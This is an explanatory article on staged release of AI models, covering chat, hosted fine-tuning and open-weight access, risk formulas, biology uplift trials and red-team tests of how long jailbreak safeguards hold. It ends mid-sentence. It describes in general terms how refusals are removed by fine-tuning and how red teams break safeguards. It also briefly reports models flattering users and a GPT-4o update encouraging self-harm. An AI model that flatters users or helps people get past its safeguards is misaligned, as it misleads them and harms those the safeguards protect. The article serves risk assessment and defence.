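# Staged release of AI models: testing chat, fine-tuning and open-weight access before widening it

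## Levels of access to an AI model and what each leaves in the developer's hands

In a staged release, a developer widens access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model step by step, deciding before each step whether to go ahead. It might let its own staff use a new model first, then a few outsiders whose identity it has checked, then the public, and finally perhaps publish the model itself for anyone to download. Each step lets people do more with the model and leaves the developer less able to see or correct what they do. The developer can reverse every step except publishing the model. As a rule, it opens a level only when tests of what that level enables support doing so.

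### The model and what surrounds it

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, turns a written request (the prompt) into text or computer code. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the outputs are what the developer wants. The weights are stored as a large file. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and anyone who has it and the computers to run it can use and alter the model.

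Most users never receive that file. They have chat access, which researchers call sampling. They can send prompts and receive outputs, either in an app or through an application programming interface (API) that lets other software send requests, but they cannot change the model. Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand medical notes. With hosted fine-tuning, the customer supplies the examples and the provider runs the training on its own servers, so the customer gets a custom model without receiving its weights.

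Developers build some safeguards against misuse into a model's weights by fine-tuning it on examples of declining dangerous requests, so that it learns to refuse similar ones. Other safeguards sit outside the model, including filters on prompts and outputs, logs in which staff can spot patterns of abuse, and account bans. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that once weights are public, anyone running the model on their own machine can trivially switch off the external filters, and that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the built-in safeguards of any model.

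### What a model can do and what it will do when asked

Trained refusals make it harder to test what a model can do. If a tester asks for help with one step in making a biological weapon and the model declines, the tester learns how the model responds to that wording but almost nothing about whether it could have answered correctly. Another user might get the answer with a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around the refusals) or by training the model to stop refusing.

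A developer has to measure capability and safeguards separately. In red-teaming, testers act as hostile users to find out how much work it takes to get past the safeguards. Elicitation tests capability by trying to get the most out of a model through better prompting, tools such as web search, or further training. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is. Casper and colleagues cite work in which a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning made a model significantly more capable than advertised.

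A developer can train a refusal-free version of a model, a copy that complies with every request, and keep it in-house for measurement. Its scores estimate how much help users could get if every safeguard failed. If this copy gives little help with anything dangerous, there is little for the safeguards to prevent. If it gives a lot, the decision to widen access depends on which safeguards will still work at the new level. Testing the refusal-free version doesn't show what a hostile user might add by training the model on new material. To measure that, the developer has to do this kind of training itself, a test known as malicious fine-tuning.

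### The levels

*Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) separates the style of access (sampling from a model, inspecting it, fine-tuning it, modifying it) from the group that gets it. A developer can widen access by admitting more people or by letting the same people do more. The table lists combinations of the two in the order a cautious release would usually follow.

| Access level | What the user can do | Monitor | Filter | Patch | Revoke |
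|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff run the model; some can reach the weights | Yes, through company logs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vetted chat | Users with a checked identity and purpose send prompts and receive outputs | Yes, and each exchange leads back to a known person | Yes, with looser settings for trusted users if the developer wishes | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes, user by user |
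| Public chat | Anyone who signs up sends prompts and receives outputs | Yes, but the developer knows less about who is asking | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes, though a banned user may open a new account |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers also train their own variant on their own data | Yes: the training data, the variant and its use | Yes, but the customer's training may weaken refusals | Yes for the filters; each variant needs its own check | Yes: the provider can switch off a variant or close the service |
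| Downloadable weights | Anyone runs, inspects, retrains, merges and passes on the model | No, on private copies | Only where the user keeps the filters | Only where the user installs the new version | No; the developer can only remove its own download link |

Developers lose the most control between the last two rows. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, puts the critical boundary at the same place, beyond which a developer can no longer update filters, withdraw API access, watch how people use the model or shut it down. A developer loses much less control by moving from vetted to public chat, but developers do use that boundary. Anthropic, for example, kept its Mythos model from the public in 2026 because of its hacking abilities.

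In hosted fine-tuning, the customer changes the model while the provider monitors the process. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists the usual checks as filtering the training data, testing the tuned model, and moderating its use. Microsoft's Azure cloud service includes the first two. A training job fails if the data contains harmful material above a set severity, and every tuned model goes through a safety evaluation before the customer can deploy it. These checks can miss a harmful dataset that looks innocuous, but the provider can still shut the model off.

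That makes the service a natural way to test a model before releasing its weights, and Casper and colleagues mention it as one possible stage before open release. OpenAI is phasing out its self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had not used it before, and its remaining active customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

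In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its chat models, but restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. That August it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues contrast the two cases, noting that OpenAI could not reverse the second release and that people download the model more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main hosting site for open models.

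Every download of an open-weight model is a complete copy that runs without any connection to the developer. Hosting sites can delete the copies they hold, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but a motivated person will find the file somewhere else. Some releases never depended on a hosting site. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral AI published over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Altered copies spread the same way, so once one person strips out the refusals, others can download that version instead of making their own.

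A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer see who is using the model, which matters as much as being unable to recall it. OpenAI (2024), in a submission to the NTIA, described working with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Had the weights been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware, where OpenAI could not have detected them. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells hosted access, but the reasoning is hard to dispute.

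*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) observes that a technology's effect depends partly on things that change after release, such as which complementary tools exist. A developer that hosts its model can revisit its decision when a new tool makes the model more dangerous. A developer that publishes the weights decides only once, so it has to judge in advance how the model will combine with tools and training methods that nobody has invented yet.

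Not everyone who can download a leading open model can run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculate that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight high-end graphics processors, which cost about $200,000 before the cost of servers. Renting is cheaper, and small models trained to imitate the big ones can run on a personal computer. Still, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that at the frontier the risk from altered weights lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Cost narrows the group of likely misusers, at least until hardware gets cheaper, but it doesn't exclude those with the most resources.

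### From larger models to more users

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, a program that could write coherent paragraphs was new. The company worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It had trained the model in four sizes and published the weights, also called parameters, from the smallest model up: 124 million in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Between releases, staff watched online forums for signs of misuse, and four research institutions studied the larger models early, under a legal agreement or through a secure sampling interface (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019).

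The monitoring found discussion of misuse but very little evidence of actual misuse. The OpenAI team cautioned that watching forums would not reveal what a government or a skilled criminal group was doing. Withholding weights also delays access only while nobody else can make an equivalent model, and students at Brown University had meanwhile built and published a similar one, partly to show that they could.

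Each stage of the GPT-2 release was itself a publication of weights, so OpenAI could stop at any point but could not take back the models it had already published. Limiting the model's size also limited its useful abilities, because a smaller model is worse at everything. Shevlane classes the release as selective disclosure, meaning that the developer decides which pieces of information to hand over. He argues that this cannot work well for software, because people either have too little to use the program at all or have enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot prone to offensive replies. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but determined users could find a substitute online.

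Shevlane's alternative is structured access. A model is a file that people can copy, but it is also a tool, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. To do this, the developer needs rules on who may use the model and for what, and barriers that stop users from getting round those rules by modifying or rebuilding it. Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020 through an API. OpenAI said it chose an API to earn money and because it felt safer to start there and "broaden access over time" than to publish something it could not adjust.

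This changed what staged release meant. In 2019, each stage was the irreversible release of a larger model. Since GPT-3, developers have mostly widened access to a single model in stages, by adding users and functions, and they can reverse each stage until they publish the weights.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open, where the training data and code are public too. Staged release fits awkwardly on this scale because it is a way of moving between the other levels. Solaiman argues that more open systems are easier for outsiders to audit but harder for anyone to control, and this has held up. Solaiman also records a staged plan that failed in 2022, when Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before a planned release of the weights, and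 someone leaked the weights 12 days in.

### What open weights are good for

Deciding whether to publish weights is hard because publishing gives up control but also gives people things that hosted access provides badly or not at all.

Research is the clearest case for access to a model's weights, because interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, often requires them. Casper and colleagues, who write mostly about the dangers, credit the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Outsiders with the weights can also audit a model by comparing the developer's claims with its behaviour and by attacking it with the same tools an adversary would use.

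Privacy matters most to organizations like hospitals and banks, which can run an open model on their own machines without sending patient or client data to anyone. They can also keep the model for as long as they like. OpenAI is shutting down GPT-5 in its API on December 11, 2026, and when it retires a model, customers also lose their fine-tuned variants of it. But it can't withdraw gpt-oss-120b from people who have already downloaded it.

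Open weights also let firms and universities build on models they could not afford to train, and let speakers of smaller languages adapt a model when its developer has no commercial reason to do so. Tse and colleagues count this among the ways openness spreads power beyond a few companies and countries. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind their framework, develops open models itself. Shevlane is sceptical, arguing that giving everyone a copy lets each person use the technology but gives them no say in how others use it, and that the people who gain most may be those who already have money, data and legal authority. His argument seems right for surveillance software but is less convincing for a start-up that would otherwise depend on a competitor's API.

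The argument that open models help defenders is the most contested. Security teams can inspect an open model, adapt it and run it on their own systems to find vulnerabilities or respond to a break-in, without relying on a few providers. Attackers can use the same model. Zhang notes that an attacker needs one working exploit while the defender has to cover every route in, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers have the advantage, at least in the short term.

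Hosted access could supply some of the benefits of open weights. Shevlane suggests that outside researchers could send their interpretability tools to a developer, who would run them on the private model and return the results. This would help with audits and some research, but not with the needs of a hospital that cannot let its data leave the building. So the benefit to weigh against the risk of publishing the weights is whatever they add beyond the best hosted access the developer is willing to offer, which will differ from model to model.

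The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models "not capable enough to be dangerous", depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Tse and colleagues repeat that judgement in their framework for frontier models but omit the condition about danger. That condition is getting harder to meet, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates that advanced open models now trail the best proprietary ones by only several months.

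## The release procedure, step by step

To find out whether a model is too weak to be dangerous, and how far to open it if it isn't, a developer can go through the same six steps before each widening of access:

1. Name the harms that matter and the people likely to attempt them.
2. Test the model with at least the access and tools that the next group of users would have.
3. Compare the estimated risk with a limit.
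4. Release at the widest level of access that stays under the limit.
5. Watch what users do, and keep attacking the model in-house.
6. Repeat the tests before widening access again.

No industry standard prescribes these steps. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no common standard for when a developer should publish weights, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The steps below come from several proposals that share an outline but leave different parts unspecified.

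### Two versions of the rule

*Thoughts on open source AI*, a 2023 online essay, bases its protocol on one from computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in widely used software tells the affected parties, gives them time to fix it, and then publishes. When Google broke SHA-1, a function that many systems used to check that data was genuine, it allowed 90 days. Under the essay's protocol, someone evaluates a model for significant new harms, discloses them, and works with others until society can withstand everyone having the model. The developer may publish the weights only after that. Unlike the security researcher, the developer can't set a deadline, so the weights stay private even if a defence takes ten years to build.

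According to the essay, Llama 2, which Meta published that year, probably enabled no significant new harm, so there was nothing to fix and Meta could release it at once. At the other extreme, a model that could teach anyone to make a black hole out of rocks and air would stay private permanently.

The essay leaves open who evaluates the model, who hears the results and who certifies that society is ready. Its author endorsed only about half of it, mainly out of doubt that evaluators would find all the new harms. Millions of users will try more things than any test team, and a stronger proprietary model released a few months later might make the published one dangerous when the two are used together. One commenter objected that no model could ever pass because the range of possible harms is so wide, and that nobody else has a reason to build the defences or sign the certificate. A reply limited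 the rule to training runs above some amount of computing power, which exempts small developers but doesn't resolve either objection.

The protocol also depends on a time lag. In the essay's scenario, open models stay two years behind the best proprietary ones, which guard against attacks in the meantime. The actual lag is now several months. The author conceded that if defences can't keep up, the protocol amounts to "a ban on open source AI with extra steps".

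Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from July 2026, gives a rule that can be applied before defences are finished: at each step, "choose the most open option the evidence supports". The company publishes open models and runs a hosted fine-tuning service, so it has a commercial interest in a fine-tuning stage, but its argument for one is sound. Defenders need capable models to build defences, but each expansion of access also admits people who might misuse the models, and a provider can monitor and revoke hosted access.

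Defenders get early chat access to find and patch weaknesses, and vetted defenders get fine-tuning access to build detectors. Vetted safety researchers can examine the model's internals. The public gets monitored access, which shows what kinds of misuse to expect once the controls are removed. The stages needn't end in open weights, and a model that fails today may pass later because the defences have improved.

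Thinking Machines applied this thinking to its own model, Inkling, and published the weights after judging that they would add no material risk beyond that of existing open models. But it admits it hasn't settled what evidence justifies a move to the next stage, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what changes should pause it, or how to measure whether society is ready. These are most of what a developer would need to know to apply the rule. The company says a more detailed framework will follow.

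Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, propose a grid of access styles and user groups, so that a company decides separately about, say, fine-tuning for trusted researchers and chat for the public. They also want companies to commit in advance to the conditions for widening access ("roll-forward") and restricting it ("roll-back"). Part of the reason is that more open access may bring in more paying customers even when it also helps malicious users, so a company that sets its conditions after seeing the test results will be tempted to choose ones it has already met.

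### Attackers and their tools

"Terrorists" is too vague a description to design a test around. Zhang examined what twelve developers' safety policies assumed about attackers as of April 2026. The coding company Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker. Zhang proposes that developers specify six attributes of the attacker before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment and facilities, money, and time.

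These details change results. If a model solves a task once in a hundred tries, whether that counts as a success depends on how many tries the attacker can make and whether they know enough to recognise the right answer among 99 wrong ones.

For open weights, Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attacker, from ordinary users who rely on published tricks to teams with resources comparable to the developer's. Testers should not test for each kind in isolation, because ordinary users can download a copy of the model that a skilled team has stripped of its refusals. To find out what a novice could do with published weights, testers should give the novice that copy.

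The second step includes the words "at least" because testers with worse tools than the users will underestimate the risk. According to the 2023 essay, evaluators should be able to fine-tune the model, build tools around it and use the best proprietary model for help, since users of published weights could do all three. Under the OpenAI policy that Zhang quotes, testers similarly match their effort to "the level of expected access". A test through a chat window can therefore support only a chat release, so Kembery and Reed want separate measurements for chat, fine-tuning and weights.

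David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang cites, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If a tester gets a working answer out of the model, the capability is there, but when even a well-equipped tester fails, someone more skilled or more patient might still succeed. A developer therefore needs two figures from each test: a best guess and an upper estimate that allows for what the testers missed.

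### The rule in symbols

Someone who holds the weights can do nearly everything a fine-tuning customer can do, and that customer can do everything a chat user can. If C stands for the most capability a user can obtain, then

C(chat) ≤ C(fine-tuning) ≤ C(weights).

This ordering saves work. If attackers could do little harm with the weights, they could do little with chat access either, so a developer that tests the weights thoroughly and finds nothing dangerous can skip the chat and fine-tuning tests for that harm. Similarly, if a model is too dangerous for public chat, its weights are too dangerous to release.

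The ordering can fail for models that are too expensive for most people to run, at least until another company hosts them, because someone who has the weights but not suitable hardware can do less than someone with a chat account. It can also fail if the provider has private tools that make its hosted model work better than the bare weights, a possibility raised in the comments on *Staged release*, a post by Zach Stein-Perlman.

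Risk depends on more than capability. A simple estimate of the expected number of harmful successes, R, over some period such as a year is

R = N × p × (1 − d).

N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt would succeed if the provider did nothing to stop it, and d is the share of those would-be successes that the provider stops through refusals, filters or account bans. As access widens, p rises because users can get more out of the model. At the last step, open weights, d falls to zero because the provider can't stop anything on a private machine and the user can train the refusals away. The developer then releases at the widest level where the upper estimate of R is below the limit. How to choose that limit and whether to count all the harm or only what the release adds are separate problems.

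Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, arrive at the same rule in more general notation. X is the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download), and K is the strength of the provider's control, which weakens as X grows. The permitted access is the largest X at which the risk R, given K, does not exceed a maximum. They propose that a regulator set this maximum, which developers now mostly set themselves.

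Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work out a fuller version for hosted models. They treat the chance of success as a function of the time t that an attacker invests, and average it over how long attackers are willing to keep going:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from each success, and f(t) is the distribution of time that attackers spend. The risk the model adds is R with the safeguarded model available minus R with no model.

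In this version of the procedure, safeguards work by slowing the attacker down. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and makes two requests a day. Without safeguards, the work takes 30 days. If getting around the safeguards adds 45 days in total, the attacker reaches the same chance of success on day 75 instead of day 30, and anyone who gives up after two months never reaches it. The developer measures the delay by paying a red team to extract answers to a set of harmful requests and timing how long it takes.

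Clymer and colleagues leave out open-weight models, for which the delay would shrink to the time it takes to remove the refusals or download a copy with them already removed. They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that it is still generally better than no model. That seems right, as long as nobody mistakes the output for a measurement. Writing the estimate down at least shows which guess the decision depends on.

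### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer expects 200 attempts a year at some serious harm and will accept an expected total of less than one success. Its testers give a best guess for p at each level and an upper estimate three times as high.

| Access level | p (upper estimate) | d | R (upper estimate) | Best guess under 1? | Upper estimate under 1? |
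|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.005 (0.015) | 0.9 | 0.1 (0.3) | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.9 | 0.4 (1.2) | Yes | No |
| Published weights | 0.02 (0.06) | 0 | 4 (12) | No | No |

For chat, 200 attempts with a 0.5% chance of success each would give one success on average. The provider stops nine in ten, which leaves an expected 0.1 successes. The developer could open fine-tuning if it relied on its best guesses, but it can open only chat under the upper estimates.

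In this example, fine-tuning would pass if better testing brought the upper estimate of p below 0.05, or if the provider learned to stop about 92% of the would-be successes instead of 90%. Either might take a few months of work. For the weights to pass, the upper estimate of p would have to fall below 0.005, a twelfth of its present value, and better monitoring would not help.

A small error in d matters a great deal when d is high. If the provider stops 80% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, instead of the assumed 90%, twice as many get through and every hosted figure in the table doubles, though chat still passes. Using 0.9 for fine-tuning is optimistic, since customers' training can weaken the model's refusals.

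The table holds N at 200 throughout, but the developer can change it by choosing who gets access. *Beyond the Binary* suggests letting only credentialed researchers download the most capable models, as some medical databases do with patient data. If such researchers would account for 10 of the 200 attempts, the upper estimate for the weights is 10 × 0.06 = 0.6, which passes. If one of them leaks the file, the estimate goes back to 12, so a chance of a leak above about 3.5% would push the expected total over the limit. Such a leak happened with LLaMA, which Meta announced in February 2023 for approved researchers only and whose weights leaked early the next month.

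### Watching before widening

Once a level of access is open, the developer can observe some of what it previously had to guess. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to hold back the weights until a closed or structured release has run for long enough without substantial harm. Kembery and Reed similarly suggest keeping the model on a closely monitored API for a sustained period when the test evidence is unclear.

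Clymer and colleagues say the red team should keep looking for ways past the safeguards for as long as the model is in service, including by searching the internet and buying jailbreaks on black markets, as a real attacker might. If the estimated risk is rising toward the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

The one-month reaction time was chosen arbitrarily and then checked in a simulation where someone finds a jailbreak that works on any request. With the example settings, risk took three months to cross the limit because the simulated novices need a long time to complete an attack, so reacting within a month was soon enough. A month would be too slow for harms that take only a few days, and no reaction time is short enough once the weights are public.

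A period of chat access with few problems is weaker evidence about the safety of open weights than it looks. During this period, the developer can measure how many people try to misuse the model and how often the safeguards catch them. The catch rate becomes irrelevant once the weights are published, and the number of attempts may underestimate later misuse, because a serious attacker who expects the weights to come out next month has good reason to wait.

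A fine-tuning stage resembles open-weight release more closely, but only if customers can train the model on whatever data they like. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using fine-tuning as a step towards open weights will typically not want to restrict the training data, because it wants to see realistic misuse. Malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise what they were doing. But an unfiltered service stops fewer attacks, so it may exceed a limit that a filtered one would meet. The developer can restrict the service to vetted customers, but vetting keeps out the people whose misuse it wants to observe. The monitored stages can therefore supplement the developer's own attacks on the model, but not replace them.

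Test results also go out of date. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again whenever a model's training data, later training, design, tools or form of release changes materially. They warn that small increases in risk over successive releases can add up even when each one looks acceptable. A developer that compares every new model only with the last one could miss the cumulative increase.

### Whether staging is superfluous

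In *Staged release*, Stein-Perlman doubts that staging is worth much for models available only through a provider. If a company assesses risk well enough to find any dangerous capability, leaves a margin in case it missed something, makes its model hard to jailbreak and monitors use, then staging "seems superfluous". Most new models are also only slightly better than the last, so there is little need to introduce them gradually.

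Under the formula, the first argument is correct for a developer that knows N, p and d exactly. That developer could calculate the widest acceptable level of access and release the model at that level immediately, because nothing it observed in earlier stages would change the answer.

Stein-Perlman's own reply is that no company seemed to be doing all the rest very well, and later evidence supports this. Casper and colleagues report that most technical reports on leading open-weight models contain no tests of what happens when someone tampers with the weights. As of early 2026, they knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported attacking it by fine-tuning before release. Developers may run tests without publishing them. But OpenAI tests more than most, and an update that made GPT-4o flatter users still passed its checks, with the problem coming to light only after release.

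The argument from small jumps is weaker now that at least one model is close to a dangerous limit, because a small improvement can take it across. Stein-Perlman made the argument when models showed no warning signs of dangerous capability, and expected staging to matter more once they did. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that its public model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

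Staging would be useful even if the tests were perfect, because hospitals and software companies need time to fix the weaknesses that a new model can find, and they can do that best with early access to the model. Thinking Machines' version of the rule is stronger than a pure testing rule in this respect, although the benefit depends on defenders fixing the weaknesses before other developers release a similar model.

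The case for stages is stronger still for published weights, which Stein-Perlman set aside, because a mistake is permanent. The objection does hold for clearly weak models. If a competent team removes a small model's refusals, trains it hard on dangerous material and still gets nothing useful, a chat stage would teach the developer very little about misuse, so the developer may as well publish the weights straight away.

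## Testing what chat access enables

To decide whether a model is ready for public chat, a developer needs two numbers from the formula for R: p, the chance that an unhindered attempt succeeds, and d, the share of otherwise successful attempts that the provider stops. Testers estimate p by working with a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and d by attacking the version users will get, with its refusals and filters in place.

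The two versions can behave very differently. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and hacking. Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and has the relevant safeguards lifted.

### Task sets

The easiest way to measure a model's capability is with an exam that a computer can run and mark. Testers give the model a fixed list of questions or tasks and record how many it gets right. Zhang describes two of the standard biology exams. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on tasks like interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, written by PhD-level virologists, about problems that come up in a virus laboratory. In other exams, the model uses tools to complete tasks with many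 steps, such as breaking into a practice computer system.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model scored 48% on the hardest form of the virology test, where human experts averaged 22%. Because such tests are easy to repeat, Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several copies of the model saved during training, including some that did not refuse requests, and reported the highest score.

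Most of Anthropic's tests for dangerous capabilities are "rule-out" tests. Each covers something a dangerous model would have to be able to do, so a model that fails is probably not dangerous in that way. Passing removes that evidence of safety but doesn't show that the model is dangerous. A "rule-in" test is harder, and passing it is evidence of danger. For one group of long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out significant help to people with basic technical training, and a score above 80% as a sign of such help. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on one virus and 90% on another.

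Task sets don't involve human users, so a high score doesn't show whether anyone could use the answers. Scores can also be too high because some answers are online and the model may have memorised them in training. Tests also become too easy as models improve. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the hacking exercises in Cybench when given 30 tries at each, and Anthropic concluded that it could no longer track progress with its existing hacking tests.

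### Expert red-teaming

Experts can ask follow-up questions and notice when a fluent answer is wrong. Anthropic had more than a dozen specialists, including virologists, immunologists and biosecurity researchers, question Opus 4.6 about every stage of a biological attack, from the first idea to dissemination. They judged how much the model would help someone carry out such an attack and gave their reasons.

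Testers generally found the model useful for summarising literature and generating many ideas quickly, but it didn't consistently produce original ones. It invented citations, flattered its users and presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence. A virologist can sort the good ideas from the bad, but a beginner often can't, so the model's test scores may understate how much it helps experts and overstate how much it helps beginners.

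The results of this method depend on who the experts are and how long they have, which is its weakness. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that also tested Opus 4.6, had one week. A different panel might have reached a different view, and nobody can rerun a panel as they can an exam.

### Uplift trials

An uplift trial measures what people achieve with the model. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without it, give both groups the same task, and compare the results. Of the methods, this comes closest to measuring p directly.

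In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, explains that it was unclear whether a novice could use that knowledge at a lab bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a biology laboratory, which grew out of this question. The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got safety training and a list of goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to use.

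One group of 76 people could use the internet but no language models. The other group of 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (automatic filters) turned off. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%).

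This result doesn't rule out a moderate uplift, because the trial had too few successes, nine in total, to detect one. Participants using the models did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without the models, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A developer following the rule of using upper estimates would therefore have to plan for p to be about 2.6 times its value without the model.

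The participants' experience helps explain why the gain wasn't larger. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. By week eight, those with access to models considered them less useful than they had in week two.

Novices gain much more from models on tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet on biosecurity-related tasks that needed no lab work, and even outperformed experts. Together, the two trials suggest that much of what holds novices back is practical work, which a chat model can describe but not do for them.

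Experts already have the practical skills, so Anthropic tests whether models improve their plans. In one trial for Opus 4.6, 20 molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours over three days to design new biological workflows. Those using the model scored roughly twice as high as those with only the internet, though graders did not broadly judge any plan likely to succeed. In another trial, PhD-level experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Protocols written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic would have treated an average below 1.8 as a sign that it could no longer rule out the dangerous capability.

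That bar used to be 4.5. Anthropic tightened it after earlier rounds because it decided that even a few critical failures would stop a protocol from working in practice. The reasoning is plausible, and Opus 4.6 was on the safe side of both bars, but the change makes the test less likely to flag a model. Such a change is easier to trust when a company makes it before seeing any results.

The comparison between models is less reliable than it looks. Protocols written with the previous model, Opus 4.5, had fewer critical failures (5.6), but their writers had four days and the Opus 4.6 group had three. Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the month Opus 4.6 came out, but they had tested models from the previous summer.

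### How long the safeguards hold

Safeguard tests measure how much work it takes to get dangerous help from the version of a model the public will use. A universal jailbreak matters more in these tests than a single bad answer. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a universal jailbreak as a method that works across the many exchanges a harmful project requires. Xander Davies leads the red team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models from most of the leading developers.

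OpenAI gave the institute much more than chat access for its tests of safeguards against biological misuse. The testers received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and have individual protections turned off so they could attack the others separately. Ordinary attackers have none of this, so the testers should find weaknesses sooner. The extra access is a reasonable way to make up for having only weeks to test, when attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available.

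By December 2025, UK AISI had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, but some had become much harder to break. For certain kinds of malicious request, breaking one model took 40 times as much expert effort as breaking another released six months earlier. Davies says the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that UK AISI had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

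Davies found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists jailbreaks, so a developer can't expect safeguards to improve just because models do. Protection also varies by subject. In the same talk, Davies contrasted about five hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer therefore needs a separate value of d for each kind of harm, because an average would hide the weakest protection.

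Converting hours into d is harder. A jailbreak that takes specialists seven hours might take a novice months, or the novice might never find it. But if someone who finds it posts it online, everyone else can use it until the provider finds out and blocks it, so d depends on how fast the provider reacts as well as on how strong the safeguards were at launch.

Developers' own results are harder to interpret, because they often leave out how hard the testers tried. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said internal and external red-teaming had found no universal jailbreak, but CyberScoop, a security news site, noted that the company did not say whether testers had found partial ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's trained refusals, which are only one of several layers of protection, have clearly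 improved, but about one request in twelve still got past them.

### Why repeated tries matter

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails nine times may work on the tenth. Testers account for this with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability q, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

Here q refers to a single try at one task, and p to an attempt at serious harm, which might include hundreds of these tries.

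Testers don't know q, so they run the task n times, count the successes c, and estimate

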